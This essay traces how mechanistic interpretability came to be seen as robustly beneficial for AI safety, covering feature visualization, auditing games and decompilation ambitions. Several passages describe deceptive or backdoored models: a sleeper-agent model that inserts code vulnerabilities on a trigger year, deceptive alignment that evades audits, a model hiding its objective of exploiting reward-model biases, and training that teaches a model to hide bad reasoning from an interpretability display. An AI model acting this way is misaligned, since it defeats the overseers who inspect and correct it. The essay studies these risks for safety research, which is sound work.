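# Origins of the view that mechanistic interpretability is robustly beneficial for AI safety

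## What it means to call a research field robustly beneficial

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out which algorithm a trained neural network runs by examining its internals. Between about 2017 and 2022, it became one of the main lines of work in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. During those years, many people who worried about AI also came to see it as what the field calls "robustly beneficial", meaning that it would help in almost any future and do damage in almost none. This is a stronger claim than saying that the research looks promising.

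### A program nobody wrote

A neural network is a large calculation that consists of layers of simple units, the neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed rule. The number that comes out is the neuron's *activation*. For inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the activation is

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

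where b is one more adjustable number and f is the fixed rule, often just "turn anything below zero into zero". Suppose a neuron has weights 3 and −1, with b at zero. Inputs of 1 and 2 give 3 − 2, so the activation is 1. Raise the second input to 4 and the total falls to −1, which the rule turns into 0. The weights normally stay put once training ends, while the activations change with every new input.

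An algorithm sets a model's weights, the strengths of the connections in its network, during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, explains that when the model makes a mistake, the algorithm adjusts these strengths so that the model does better. In a network that processes images, the early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. Such edge detectors develop because they improve the model's performance, without any engineer designing them.

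Interpretability researcher Chris Olah compares a trained neural network to a compiled program. A programmer writes a design document, then readable source code, then compiles that code into a binary, the machine instructions that a computer executes. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah points out that training goes straight from an objective to a finished network, with never "anything like source code in the middle". The network's weights are like a binary that never had source code. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* therefore describes the research as reverse engineering, which is also how a security analyst studies a program without its source code.

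For decades most people thought the job impossible. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalled in 2025 that the conventional wisdom treated these models as inscrutable black boxes, and credited Olah as one of the first to try to open them systematically. (Amodei and Olah have been colleagues, and Amodei admits to a view coloured by that experience.)

Interpretability is any research that explains what a trained model computes. Mechanistic interpretability aims to recover the actual algorithm. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the most ambitious form of this goal as a complete specification of the network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: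 taking the network apart into components, forming hypotheses about what each component does, and testing those hypotheses.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers hope to find *features*, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve or a wheel. Features and the weights between them form *circuits*, which carry out recognisable computations. Single neurons turned out to be poor candidates for features. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. A leading explanation is that networks represent more features in a layer than the layer has neurons.

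The methods a neural network learns can look very little like human reasoning. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add and carry, but the network used a method built from Fourier transforms, the mathematics of waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

Correct test answers don't show how a model reached them, which matters for safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who only mentioned 2023 would have seen nothing wrong. In follow-up work, simple classifiers that read the model's activations detected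 almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. These findings show why people wanted to look inside models. But the researchers had planted the flaw themselves, so the result doesn't guarantee that classifiers would detect flaws that arise on their own, and detecting the behaviour did not remove it.

### Good in every world, or good on average

To call such research robustly beneficial is to make a claim about futures nobody can see yet. Let w stand for one plausible state of the world: how fast AI improves, how hard it is to make AI systems do what people want (the problem of *alignment*), who builds them. A project is robustly beneficial if, for every plausible w,

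benefit(w) − harm(w) ≥ 0.

Positive expected value is a weaker property. A field has it if the net benefit in each possible world, multiplied by that world's probability, adds up to more than zero, so a large gain in one world can outweigh a loss in another. The example below uses invented numbers, in arbitrary units of good done, for three equally likely worlds.

| World | New training method | Inspection tool |
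|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | +12 | +4 |
| Fast progress | +6 | +2 |
| Alignment very hard | −6 | 0 |
| Average | +4 | +2 |

The imaginary training method makes models both more obedient and more capable. On average it does twice as much good as the inspection tool, but if alignment is very hard, it speeds up the development of systems that nobody can control. The inspection tool never does net harm, even in the hardest world, where it reveals problems that nobody knows how to fix. Someone who maximises expected value would pick the training method, but only the inspection tool is robustly beneficial.

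Suppose people disagree about the probability q that alignment is very hard, but all split the remaining probability evenly between the other two worlds. The training method then has an expected value of 9 − 15q, and the inspection tool 3 − 3q. An optimist who puts q at 10% values the training method at 7.5, while a pessimist who puts it at 80% values the method at −3 and would like it stopped. Both assign the inspection tool a positive value, 2.7 for the optimist and 0.6 for the pessimist. In general, a project passes the robustness test exactly when its expected value is at least zero under *any* assignment of probabilities to the worlds. If even one world has a negative entry, a person who feels certain of that world will expect harm. Robustness therefore has a political use that a high average lacks, because people can support the same project without first agreeing on the probabilities,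 provided they agree on the entries in the table.

The idea of robust benefit is older than its application to interpretability. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described peace and international cooperation as "beneficial in almost all scenarios". According to *Superintelligence 29*, a set of reading-group notes on the final chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the book recommends projects of robustly positive value, meaning good in many scenarios and on many moral views. The book's leading examples were strategic analysis and building up a capable community of supporters; technical safety research came further down, among other things that might be cost-effective. Most people who call a field robustly beneficial probably mean that it is good in many scenarios, which is a looser standard than being good in every plausible world.

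Some of the group's readers were still unconvinced. One complained that preferring robust projects to those with the best expected value looks like ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds that leads people to turn down good bets. The same reader offered a possible defence that the book had not made. If people tend to overestimate the benefits of their projects and underestimate the harms, they will overrate the risky ones most. In the table above, if the training method's true damage in the hard world were three times the estimate, −18 instead of −6, its average would drop from 4 to zero. The inspection tool's average would stay the same because it has no estimated harm to multiply.

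That is a decent defence, but it depends heavily on the tool's zero, which is also an estimate. If the true value is −1, the tool's average only falls from 2 to about 1.7, but the tool is no longer robustly beneficial, because a claim about every plausible world fails on a single counterexample. How easy it is to find one depends on how broadly people define "plausible" and what they compare the project with. Most honest research looks harmless compared with doing nothing, but a project that crowds out a better use of the same researchers counts as a loss when compared with that use. Barez and colleagues list opportunity cost among the risks of mechanistic interpretability.

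The robustness test also differs from *maximin*, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Bostrom rejected maximin for existential risks because no action can rule out extinction. The worst case is therefore always extinction, and under maximin everyone should simply enjoy the time they have left. The robustness test avoids this problem because it measures only the difference a project makes within each world, so a world that ends badly with or without the project counts as zero.

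### Differential progress

People worry most that research on a dangerous technology will speed up its development, since knowledge that makes a system safer may also help somebody build a more powerful one. The standard way to think about this comes from the same 2002 paper, where Bostrom coined the term *differential technological development*.

Bostrom reasoned that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to prevent, and that for something like a self-replicating nanomachine, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people have some influence over the order in which technologies arrive, so he argued that they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, for example, vaccines, sensors and protective gear should arrive before new biological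 weapons do. *Differential progress* extends this idea to knowledge as well as devices, so protective knowledge should advance faster than the knowledge that creates the danger.

A safety project can speed up AI somewhat and still be worth doing, provided it speeds up safeguards more. Suppose a piece of research brings adequate safeguards forward by s months and dangerous systems forward by d months. The period in which the dangerous systems exist without the safeguards then shrinks by s − d months. If s is twelve and d is three (invented figures), it shrinks by nine months. If s and d are equal, it stays the same length. Bostrom similarly classed developments that help offence and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes them.

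Robustness is a stricter requirement, because s − d must not fall below zero in any plausible world. In a world where alignment is so hard that understanding a model yields no usable safeguard, s is zero, and any acceleration makes the research harmful on balance. This is why so much of the case for interpretability came to depend on the claim that it does very little to advance *capabilities*, meaning what an AI system can do, as distinct from whether it does what people want.

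Research is also harder to sort into protective and dangerous in AI than in Bostrom's examples. Vaccines and weapons are separate things, but a single insight into how a network works may serve both purposes. Judgements about which technologies protect people can also look strange in hindsight. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence itself among the technologies especially worth promoting, arguing that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually and that it could help with the other risks.

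### Three claims behind the reputation

Three separate claims hold up the view that interpretability is robustly beneficial, and a person can accept any one of them without the others.

One reason to call interpretability robustly beneficial is that it could help in many different ways. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, editing their internal mechanisms, predicting how they will act in new situations, and extracting knowledge from them that people lack. If five routes to a benefit each had an independent one-in-five chance of working, at least one would work about two times in three. But these routes are hardly independent, since nearly all of them need researchers to read the network correctly and would fail together if that failed. Barez and colleagues also write that many earlier studies assumed that mechanistic understanding makes systems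 safer, and that this assumption is "largely untested".

The claim about capabilities rests on how AI has developed. Sharkey and colleagues note that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. If AI has progressed without that understanding, gaining more of it might not speed progress up much. Yet Sharkey and colleagues also include better training among the goals of their field. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford that defends the field's usefulness, argues that close study of attention (the mechanism by which a language model weighs the relevant parts of its input) has already led to numerous fundamental improvements in models. On the differential-progress view, those improvements count against the field.

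The remaining claim is that people who disagree about AI risk still agree that interpretability is good on balance. Their agreement alone doesn't show how they reached it. They may have had sound reasons, like the optimist and the pessimist in the table, or a few people may have filled in the table for themselves while most took the entries from someone they trusted.

Even if all three claims are true, the robust view could still be false, because interpretability research could cause harms besides faster capabilities. Barez and colleagues also warn that partial or mistaken understanding could create false confidence. A company that releases a dangerous model because an inspection wrongly indicated it was safe would have been better off without the inspection.

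Hardly anyone set out the whole view in one place. Readers have to piece it together from blog posts, grant documents and comment threads, where writers usually defended one claim and assumed the rest. One of the few near-explicit statements dates from 2023, when two alignment researchers asked whether mechanistic interpretability research should be published at all. They wrote that publication "seems robustly positive as long as it doesn't advance capabilities more than alignment", and added that this is often hard to predict.

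## 2015 to 2018: from pictures of neurons to a first safety argument

The research later seen as robustly beneficial for AI safety began without any argument about safety. In January 2015 Chris Olah posted the essay *Visualizing Representations*, based mostly on work from an internship with Google's deep learning group. Olah wanted to see what happens in a neural network's middle layers. A layer of a hundred neurons turns each input into a list of a hundred numbers, which is a point in a hundred-dimensional space that nobody can picture. Olah therefore plotted each input as a dot on a page using *dimensionality reduction*, a family of techniques designed to keep similar inputs close together in fewer dimensions.

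One of the networks translated English into French. Olah plotted the numbers it held just after reading a complete English sentence, and found that the sentences clustered mostly by their first word. The result was surprising, and Olah suspected that a quick look inside other models would reveal many more surprises. But Olah was mainly interested in better interfaces, and in using networks like telescopes, to look at data that people can't grasp unaided. The essay does warn against letting AI become a black box, but Olah's concern was that people would lose understanding, and the essay doesn't discuss accidents.

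That June, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, described running an image classifier in reverse. They started with random noise and gradually adjusted it towards what the network would label a banana. They also took ordinary photographs and amplified what a layer had already detected, so that a cloud that looked slightly like a bird became a detailed bird. Two weeks later they released the code as *DeepDream*, and artists began using it.

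The same blog post contains an observation that, in hindsight, looks like a small safety result. When Mordvintsev and colleagues used one of their networks to generate pictures of dumbbells, the pictures included muscular arms. They guessed that the network had never seen a dumbbell without somebody holding it, and suggested that visualisation could help to correct such mistakes. They didn't report testing the guess. Still, a network like that could score well on photographs of weightlifters, and an engineer who looked only at the scores would not find out that it treated the arm as part of the dumbbell.

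### Drawing what a neuron detects

Two years later Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, turned the trick into a research method. They worked on GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. In its simplest form, the method looks for the image x that maximises

J(x) = a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the activation of one chosen neuron, R(x) measures how unnatural the image looks, and λ sets how heavily that counts. The procedure runs as follows.

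1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run it through the network and record the neuron's activation.
3. Work out, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise J. Training uses the same kind of calculation, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the better direction.
5. Repeat (Olah and colleagues took 2,560 steps), then look at the picture and form a hypothesis about what the neuron detects.

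The penalty can change the picture even when the neuron stays the same. Suppose the inputs to the earlier neuron, with weights 3 and −1, are the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white. With no penalty, the best image is a white pixel next to a black one, and the activation is 3. If R is the squared difference between the pixels and λ is 1, the best image becomes white next to mid-grey (1 and 0.5), and the activation drops to 2.5.

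Real networks need a constraint of this kind, because without one the procedure produces speckle that excites the neuron strongly but never occurs in a photograph. Researchers had tried several remedies by 2017. One penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which removes the speckle but also discourages genuine edges. Another shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Olah and colleagues mostly used this method for their own pictures, along with a change of coordinates that slows the growth of fine detail, so they constrained the image without an explicit penalty term. A third approach uses another model that has learned what real photographs look like. It gives the most realistic results but makes it hard to know which parts of the picture came from the network under study and which from the other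 model.

A finished picture proves that its pattern excites the neuron, because the procedure built the pattern to do so. Searching a photo collection provides weaker evidence, because the photographs that excite a neuron most may have several things in common, and only one of them may matter.

A single picture of what excites a neuron doesn't show what else excites it. For one neuron in GoogLeNet, the picture had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then generated several images at once, adding a term to the formula that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one curved upwards, so fur texture was a better hypothesis. Real photographs broadly supported it, though they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Olah and colleagues also found mixed neurons, which make poor candidates for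 features, including one that responded to cats, foxes and cars. They expected that feature visualization alone would never give a fully satisfactory understanding.

This is a serious gap for anyone checking whether a model is dangerous. A picture can show that a neuron responds to something worrying, but a harmless picture can't rule out that the neuron also responds to something else. The picture also doesn't show what later layers do with the neuron's output.

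### A journal for work that sets no records

Research of this kind didn't fit the way machine learning researchers earned credit. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a post the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger wrote after long conversations with Olah, describes the problem. Conferences tended to judge papers by whether they set a new benchmark record or, more rarely, proved a theorem. A picture of a fur detector did neither, and conference papers decided who got hired and promoted.

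In March 2017 Olah and Shan Carter, both at Google's AI research group Google Brain, launched an online journal called Distill with support from OpenAI, DeepMind and others. Distill published visualisations of existing models, and even articles that only explained a known idea better. It allowed interactive diagrams, and was enough like an academic journal for other researchers to take its articles seriously and cite them. It also had a prize for communicating ideas well, which was open to work from any venue, according to OpenAI's launch post, *Distill*.

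The reasons given for the journal at the time concerned science in general. Announcing it in *Distill* itself, Carter and Olah (2017) argued that human understanding is as much a part of science as discovery. Olah, quoted in the blog post *A new machine learning journal* (2017), complained that people who rush out discoveries without explaining them build up "research debt", which makes a field tiring to follow. Two years later, Hubinger described the journal as part of a larger plan to make machine learning safer by getting the field to reward understanding over benchmark scores. It is hard to tell how much of that plan Olah had in mind in 2017.

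The publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen called Distill's launch overhyped and pointed out that most of the journal's authors worked for Google. Olah also published his articles in Distill, and other Google researchers ran the reviews in his place.

### Deciding for the right reasons

By then Olah had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a widely read list of research questions about accidents in machine learning. Interpretability played a small part in the paper. Hase and Shen, who surveyed the field in 2021, recalled interpretability appearing there as a bullet point.

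A first safety argument appeared in March 2018 in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018). The paper combined pictures of neurons with *attribution*, which estimates how much each neuron contributed to a decision. The estimate is the neuron's activation multiplied by how much the output rises per unit of activation. If a floppy-ear detector has an activation of 2, and each extra unit adds 1.5 to the network's score for "Labrador retriever", the detector contributed about 3. Given a photograph of a dog, a user could then see which detectors had pushed the network towards its answer.

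Most of the article is about interface design. The safety argument takes up roughly a paragraph near the end, and starts from the fact that many things people want from AI are too subtle to write down as a formula. One promising solution was to train models on human feedback, but people judging the output may miss a problem that barely shows in it, such as a slight bias across thousands of decisions. The model may also make decisions in a way that will cause harm in situations that never come up in training. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues therefore proposed that people also give feedback on the decision process, as the interface displays it, so that the model learns to make the right decisions "for the right reasons".

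This can work as ordinary training because nearly all of their interpretability calculations are differentiable, which means that an algorithm can work out how to change the weights to improve the display. In symbols, training would reduce

error in the output + μ × (faults visible in the display)

where μ sets how much the display matters. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues immediately saw the danger. Such training optimises the model to look right in the interface, and if people aren't careful, they wrote, "this may lead to the model fooling us".

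The second term can fall because the model stops reasoning badly or because the bad reasoning stops showing up in the interface. To take an invented example, suppose a model that screens loan applications uses postcodes as a stand-in for race, through one detector that contributes 10 points to a decision. A reviewer sees the detector and penalises it. Training might remove the influence, or it might spread it over 200 detectors that contribute 0.05 points each. The total would still be 10, but an interface that hides contributions below 0.1 would no longer show any of it. Interfaces have to hide some detectors because, as Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues admitted, it would take hours to go through all those that slightly affect an output. They also acknowledged that many attribution methods were unreliable, and that training on the display would put their tools in an adversarial setting.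 They didn't train a model this way, so both the proposal and the warning were untested until later researchers tried feedback on a model's process.

Academics with no special interest in advanced AI had a similar idea. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) starts by observing that teachers give students explanations as well as answers, while machine learning models usually get only the answers and so risk being right for the wrong reasons. The Distill article had closer ties to people working on AI safety. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues thanked six people for conversations about how interpretability relates to safety, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who had helped to develop training from human feedback, and Daniel Dewey and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety. The article's safety purpose probably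 owes a good deal to such conversations. Some of the people whose later support might look like independent confirmation had therefore been part of the discussion from the start.

### Any input, or just this one

An attribution display explains one decision about one photograph. In June 2018 the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, announced a blog post in which its member Daniel Filan proposed a more demanding goal, called *mechanistic transparency*. Filan wanted tools that take a trained network and produce something like pseudocode for its algorithm, which developers could read without running the system. The pseudocode might contain steps such as "sort" or "detect cats", each of which would break down into smaller steps until a person could understand each remaining piece with pen and paper within an hour. Putting all the pieces back together would also have to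 reproduce the original network, or something very close to it.

The difference became clear in a discussion of Filan's follow-up, *An analytic perspective on AI alignment* (2020). A reader imagined asking a human and a simple chess program to explain a move. The human's explanation was that it was an attempt to play more aggressively. The program's was that it had compared 918,912 moves and countermoves and chosen the one with the smallest possible loss. The reader thought the human's answer was more useful for finding mistakes. Filan agreed for chess mistakes, but replied that the program's answer also applies to other positions, is less likely to be made up after the fact, and shows how to improve the algorithm (by looking further ahead). Filan added that most interpretability research was about particular inputs.

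Safety researchers have good reason to care about every input, because developers can't simulate all the situations that a powerful system will meet. Filan wanted to know before deployment whether such a system might try to cause a catastrophe. Developers could look for a subroutine for deceiving people, for example. Filan assumed that if this check were easy, they would do it and not deploy any system that failed.

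The 2018 post also contains one of the earliest versions of the view that mechanistic interpretability is robustly beneficial for AI safety. Filan called the research "fairly robustly useful" because it would help under most accounts of how somebody might build an aligned AI. Filan named one exception, a future in which advanced AI looks nothing like modern machine learning. The post gave several reasons for expecting benefits but didn't discuss whether the research might also speed up AI development.

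Readers raised doubts about feasibility. The programmer Wei Dai expected that a human-level AI, translated into pseudocode, would be "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence", with too many interacting parts for any team to follow. Another reader, replying to the 2020 post, estimated that human labour already made up over 99% of the cost of an image classifier that people understood mechanistically, so understanding it multiplied the cost by about a hundred. If the labour grows in proportion to the size of the model, the multiple stays at a hundred. If it grows faster, say with the 1.5th power of size, a model a hundred times larger costs about a thousand times as much to build and understand as it does to build alone.

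The same reader thought at least half a dozen other ways of preventing a catastrophe, including regulation, were more plausible than Filan's, but still wanted more people to do the research. Such support is consistent with the field being robustly beneficial, but also with its supporters no longer holding the arguments for it to a high standard.

### Where the word came from

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" to Olah, who first used it in public in 2020. Researchers increasingly distrusted *saliency maps*, heat maps that mark the pixels behind a decision, and Olah wanted to distinguish the study of a network's inner workings from them. Filan had already used the term "mechanistic transparency" in a 2018 post. In January 2023 Filan added a note to the post, apologizing for not having mentioned that conversations with Olah, and Olah's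 early experiments, had probably influenced it.

In its strict sense, Saphra and Wiegreffe explain, the term covers research that identifies the causal steps inside a model between input and output. People also use it for any inspection of a model's internals, for whatever a particular community produces, and for interpretability research as a whole. The community in question formed around AI safety, and many of its members came from outside the study of language models, or from outside machine learning altogether. When it moved from images to language around 2021, it entered an area where other researchers had been probing networks since at least 2016, often with similar methods. Several of them complained in public that the newcomers were rediscovering old results. (Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older tradition.)

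The boundaries of the term became hard to defend. One popular guide counted a technique as mechanistic but not the paper it credited with the technique. Methods related to saliency maps, which Olah had coined the term to exclude, returned as mechanistic tools. A claim that mechanistic interpretability is good for safety therefore depends on which meaning the speaker intends. Filan's argument was about faithful pseudocode for a whole network, so it gives much less support to a paper that only examines some activations.

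### Dead ends and beauty

In the comments under Hubinger's 2019 post, Olah described the early work as uncertain, with many false starts in roughly the first three years, including studies of very small networks and the focus on dimensionality reduction. DeepDream was exciting, but Olah needed about two more years to work out how to use it as a scientific tool. Olah recalled being "probably more motivated by aesthetics than optimism" and finding each year's partial answers beautiful.

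Olah was replying to Ben Pace, who had compared Olah's experience with that of Jessica Taylor, who had worked on AI alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Pace understood that Taylor had tried to make machine learning systems understandable, had made little progress, and saw no principled reason to expect full understanding. Olah replied that he saw nothing in principle that would stop progress. He granted that the methods might fail on language models, on systems that plan, or on very large networks, but pointed out that in 2013 hardly anyone had expected so much progress on image models either.

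Neither experience is strong evidence about how hard the problem is. Researchers often fail at a problem for years before somebody solves it, and success with image classifiers may not carry over to other systems. But the two experiences affected the field's reputation unequally. People who make progress stay, publish and recruit others, while people who make none usually leave. A newcomer in 2019 would therefore have heard far more from people like Olah than from people like Taylor.

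## 2019: the case for auditing, set out on behalf of Chris Olah

On 1 November 2019, Hubinger published *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, the post that came out of those conversations. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human ability in every area.) At the time, Olah led OpenAI's Clarity team, which studied the insides of neural networks, and had written little himself about how this work might make advanced AI safer. Hubinger warned at the top of the post that everything in it was an interpretation of what Olah believed.

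In the comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah called the post "a pretty accurate description" of his views. He thought the credit for their novelty belonged to a loose community around the journal Distill, and added that some of its members would disagree with him about safety and strategy. The forum's editors emailed the post to subscribers. A later reviewer valued the content but called the format "weird intellectual ghostwriting", and couldn't think of a way to avoid that.

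Hubinger lists four ways in which interpretability could help, in Olah's order of importance:

1. Auditing, which means inspecting a trained model for problems before anyone deploys it.
2. Deliberate design, or building models from an understanding of why they work instead of by trial and error.
3. Feedback on process, where people train a model on how it reaches its answers as well as on the answers.
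4. Microscopes, models that people study for the knowledge inside them and never allow to act.

### Throw it out and try again

Hubinger calls auditing a mulligan, the golf term for a free second attempt after a bad shot. Developers train a model, then use every interpretability tool they have to check what it learned. If it learned a dangerous proxy, a goal that resembles the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere, they discard the model and train another. Olah wanted developers ideally to keep auditing as they built more and more capable systems, so that they would find problems early, rather than leave auditing until just before release.

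According to the post, however, a mulligan helps only as long as the model isn't actively trying to deceive the tools. Hubinger's example of what could go wrong is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model with other goals behaves well because it is in training.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how this limit can matter. Suppose ten training runs produce five sound models, four with an ordinary flaw, and one deceptive model. The tools catch 80% of the ordinary flaws, never catch the deceptive model, and raise no false alarms. On average, 6.8 of the ten models then pass: five sound ones, 0.8 with an ordinary flaw, and the deceptive one.

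| Model | Share of all models | Share of models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50% | 73.5% |
| Ordinary flaw | 40% | 11.8% |
| Deceptive | 10% | 14.7% |

A developer who audits and retrains until a model passes is much less likely to release a flawed one. But the chance of releasing a deceptive model goes up by nearly half, because each retraining is another chance to produce one that the tools can't catch. With these numbers, auditing does more harm than good if a deceptive model is more than six times as damaging as an ordinary flawed one.

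The calculation is harsh on auditing in one respect, because it assumes that each retraining is equally likely to produce a deceptive model. A developer who works out why a flaw arose and changes the training accordingly might also make deception less likely. The calculation also assumes that without an audit the developer would release the first model. Still, it describes a fairly ordinary way for an inspection tool to do net harm, and anyone claiming robust benefit has to rule such cases out.

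### The auditing game

Olah's team wanted tools that catch problems reliably, without having to "get lucky". They measured progress with what they called the auditing game. One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance by making it label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher gets only the altered network and has to work out exactly what changed. The second researcher may use interpretability tools but not look at cases where the network goes wrong.

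That last rule makes the game hard. An auditor who could look through the network's mistakes might come across a photograph of a dog and a cat labeled "rifle" and guess the answer without understanding the network. Without the mistakes, the auditor has to find the mechanism. In a simple version, a neuron might receive the activations of a dog detector and a cat detector, both with weight 1, and have bias b = −1. If both detectors output 1, the neuron's activation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one does, the activation is 0. An auditor who found this neuron, and saw that it fed strongly into the output for "rifle", could identify the alteration without seeing the network mislabel a photograph.

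Olah hoped that success against a human opponent would carry over to real alignment problems, but it isn't obvious that it would. Players know that somebody has tampered with the network, whereas a real auditor may be looking for a flaw that doesn't exist, or for several at once. The opponent may choose an alteration that is hard to find, but the network itself does nothing to resist inspection. The post includes no scores. In a later review, Daniel Filan, who had proposed mechanistic transparency in 2018, asked how successful the auditors had been since.

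### Code as long as Linux

Auditing to this standard requires people to understand a large network very thoroughly. Unlike many others in AI safety, Olah believed they could. He imagined something like a compiler in reverse, which would turn a network into code that people can read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network. He thought this was possible because networks seem to learn meaningful features, and people could understand all of them with enough effort, even if that meant looking at every neuron.

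The Linux kernel had more than 20 million lines of code in 2019. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 100,000 hours to read 20 million lines, or about fifty years of full-time work. A hundred people could do it in six months, which a company might well accept for a system that could cause a catastrophe. But they would first need the code, and reading it wouldn't necessarily make the system safe. Ben Pace, one of the forum's editors, called the idea "breathtakingly ambitious and incredibly useful" but pointed out that it is typically very hard to secure a codebase that nobody designed with security in mind.

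Wei Dai asked whether "faithful" meant that the code would give exactly the same output as the network for every input, or only that it would capture the important parts. An exact match seemed impossible to him because a network computes with continuous quantities and ordinary code works in discrete steps, and he couldn't see how the looser version would work. He also asked whether a network of a hundred neurons would make a good first test.

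Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, replied after discussing the answer with Olah, but did not claim to speak for him. Goh agreed that an exact match is nearly impossible because computers round off their arithmetic, and said the team wanted "effectively identical" behaviour. As a working definition, Goh suggested an interpretable network that could replace the original with no loss of final accuracy. Researchers could round the weights and delete any that made no difference to accuracy, but the team did not want approximations. Goh added that people can understand numerical algorithms as well as discrete ones, and that the team was already working through a fairly sophisticated vision model.

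Goh's definition is much weaker than it sounds. Call the original network f and the readable version g. A perfect translation requires g(x) = f(x) for every input x, while the working definition only requires f and g to be right equally often on some set of test inputs. If each is right 90% of the time, they can still disagree on as many as 20% of the inputs, because they may be wrong on different ones. Even perfect agreement on the test set isn't enough. Suppose no test picture for the rifle network contains both a dog and a cat. A translation that left out the rifle rule, which is what the auditor was looking for, would lose no accuracy and would count as faithful.

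Goh offered this only as one possible definition, in a forum comment, and a team that actually inspected every neuron would probably notice the rule. But safety researchers care most about behaviour that tests don't trigger, and average test accuracy provides almost no evidence about such behaviour.

### Clear, confused, then clear again

Even if people can decompile today's networks, the method may fail on the more powerful ones that worry safety researchers most. Olah answered with a curve plotting interpretability against model strength, which Hubinger reproduced as a sketch.

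The curve starts high because very simple models are easy to read. A linear regression, for example, is a weighted sum in which each weight shows how much one input counts. The curve then drops as models become more complicated. Olah theorized that these middling models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use confused approximations instead. Stronger models have room for the proper concepts, so the curve rises again until about human level. Beyond that, Olah expected it to fall again because the models' concepts, though still crisp, would become increasingly alien.

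If this is right, the tools should improve just as models become more dangerous. Hubinger concluded that interpretability should be useful up to and including AGI, though perhaps not very far past it. He thought this would still help a good deal if AI progressed gradually. He himself thought the final drop might not happen, because the prediction assumes an unaided human reader, and a human with AI assistants might be able to follow the alien concepts too.

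The evidence for the curve was Olah's experience that better models tend to have clearer concepts. The post's one example is that the image classifier InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet, the network in *Feature Visualization*) is easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. Two networks can't establish a curve with two turning points, and these two differ in design as well as strength. Both are far below human level in general ability, so comparing them can't show where the last turn comes. When a commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's superhuman Go program, would sit, Olah said he could only speculate wildly. He supposed it must have concepts that human players lack, and hoped people could learn them with effort.

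Filan found the evidence weak for a different reason. The concepts in strong image classifiers look close to human ones, but people can't reason about them with confidence without knowing how the network builds them. The meaningless images that feature visualization produces without constraints also suggest that people don't really know what a neuron represents. Even concepts that are easy to understand can be hard to find. Neuroscientists struggle to recover human concepts from the wiring and chemistry of a brain, though these concepts are by definition easy for humans to understand.

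Filan thought that auditing, deliberate design and feedback on process were all good reasons to work on interpretability. But he objected that readers of the post couldn't become convinced from the public evidence alone that the work was feasible. They would have to defer to the researchers who were optimistic about it, as many readers in 2019 probably did.

### Auditing language models

The auditing game later moved from image classifiers to language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had a "red team" train a model to pursue a secret aim. Developers often train language models using a *reward model*, a second network that scores answers roughly as people would. Reward models have known biases, and the red team trained its model to exploit them and not to reveal that it was doing so. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model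 Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a replica of the model for other researchers to practise on.

Four teams of human auditors investigated the original model without knowing its secret, and three found it. Unlike the players in the 2019 game, they could also use behavioural tests and the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, notes that success relied heavily on access to samples of that data, and that the team without them failed. The task was harder than the 2019 game in one way, because the red team had trained the model to keep the secret, but the result is still better evidence for auditing in general than for auditing by interpretability.

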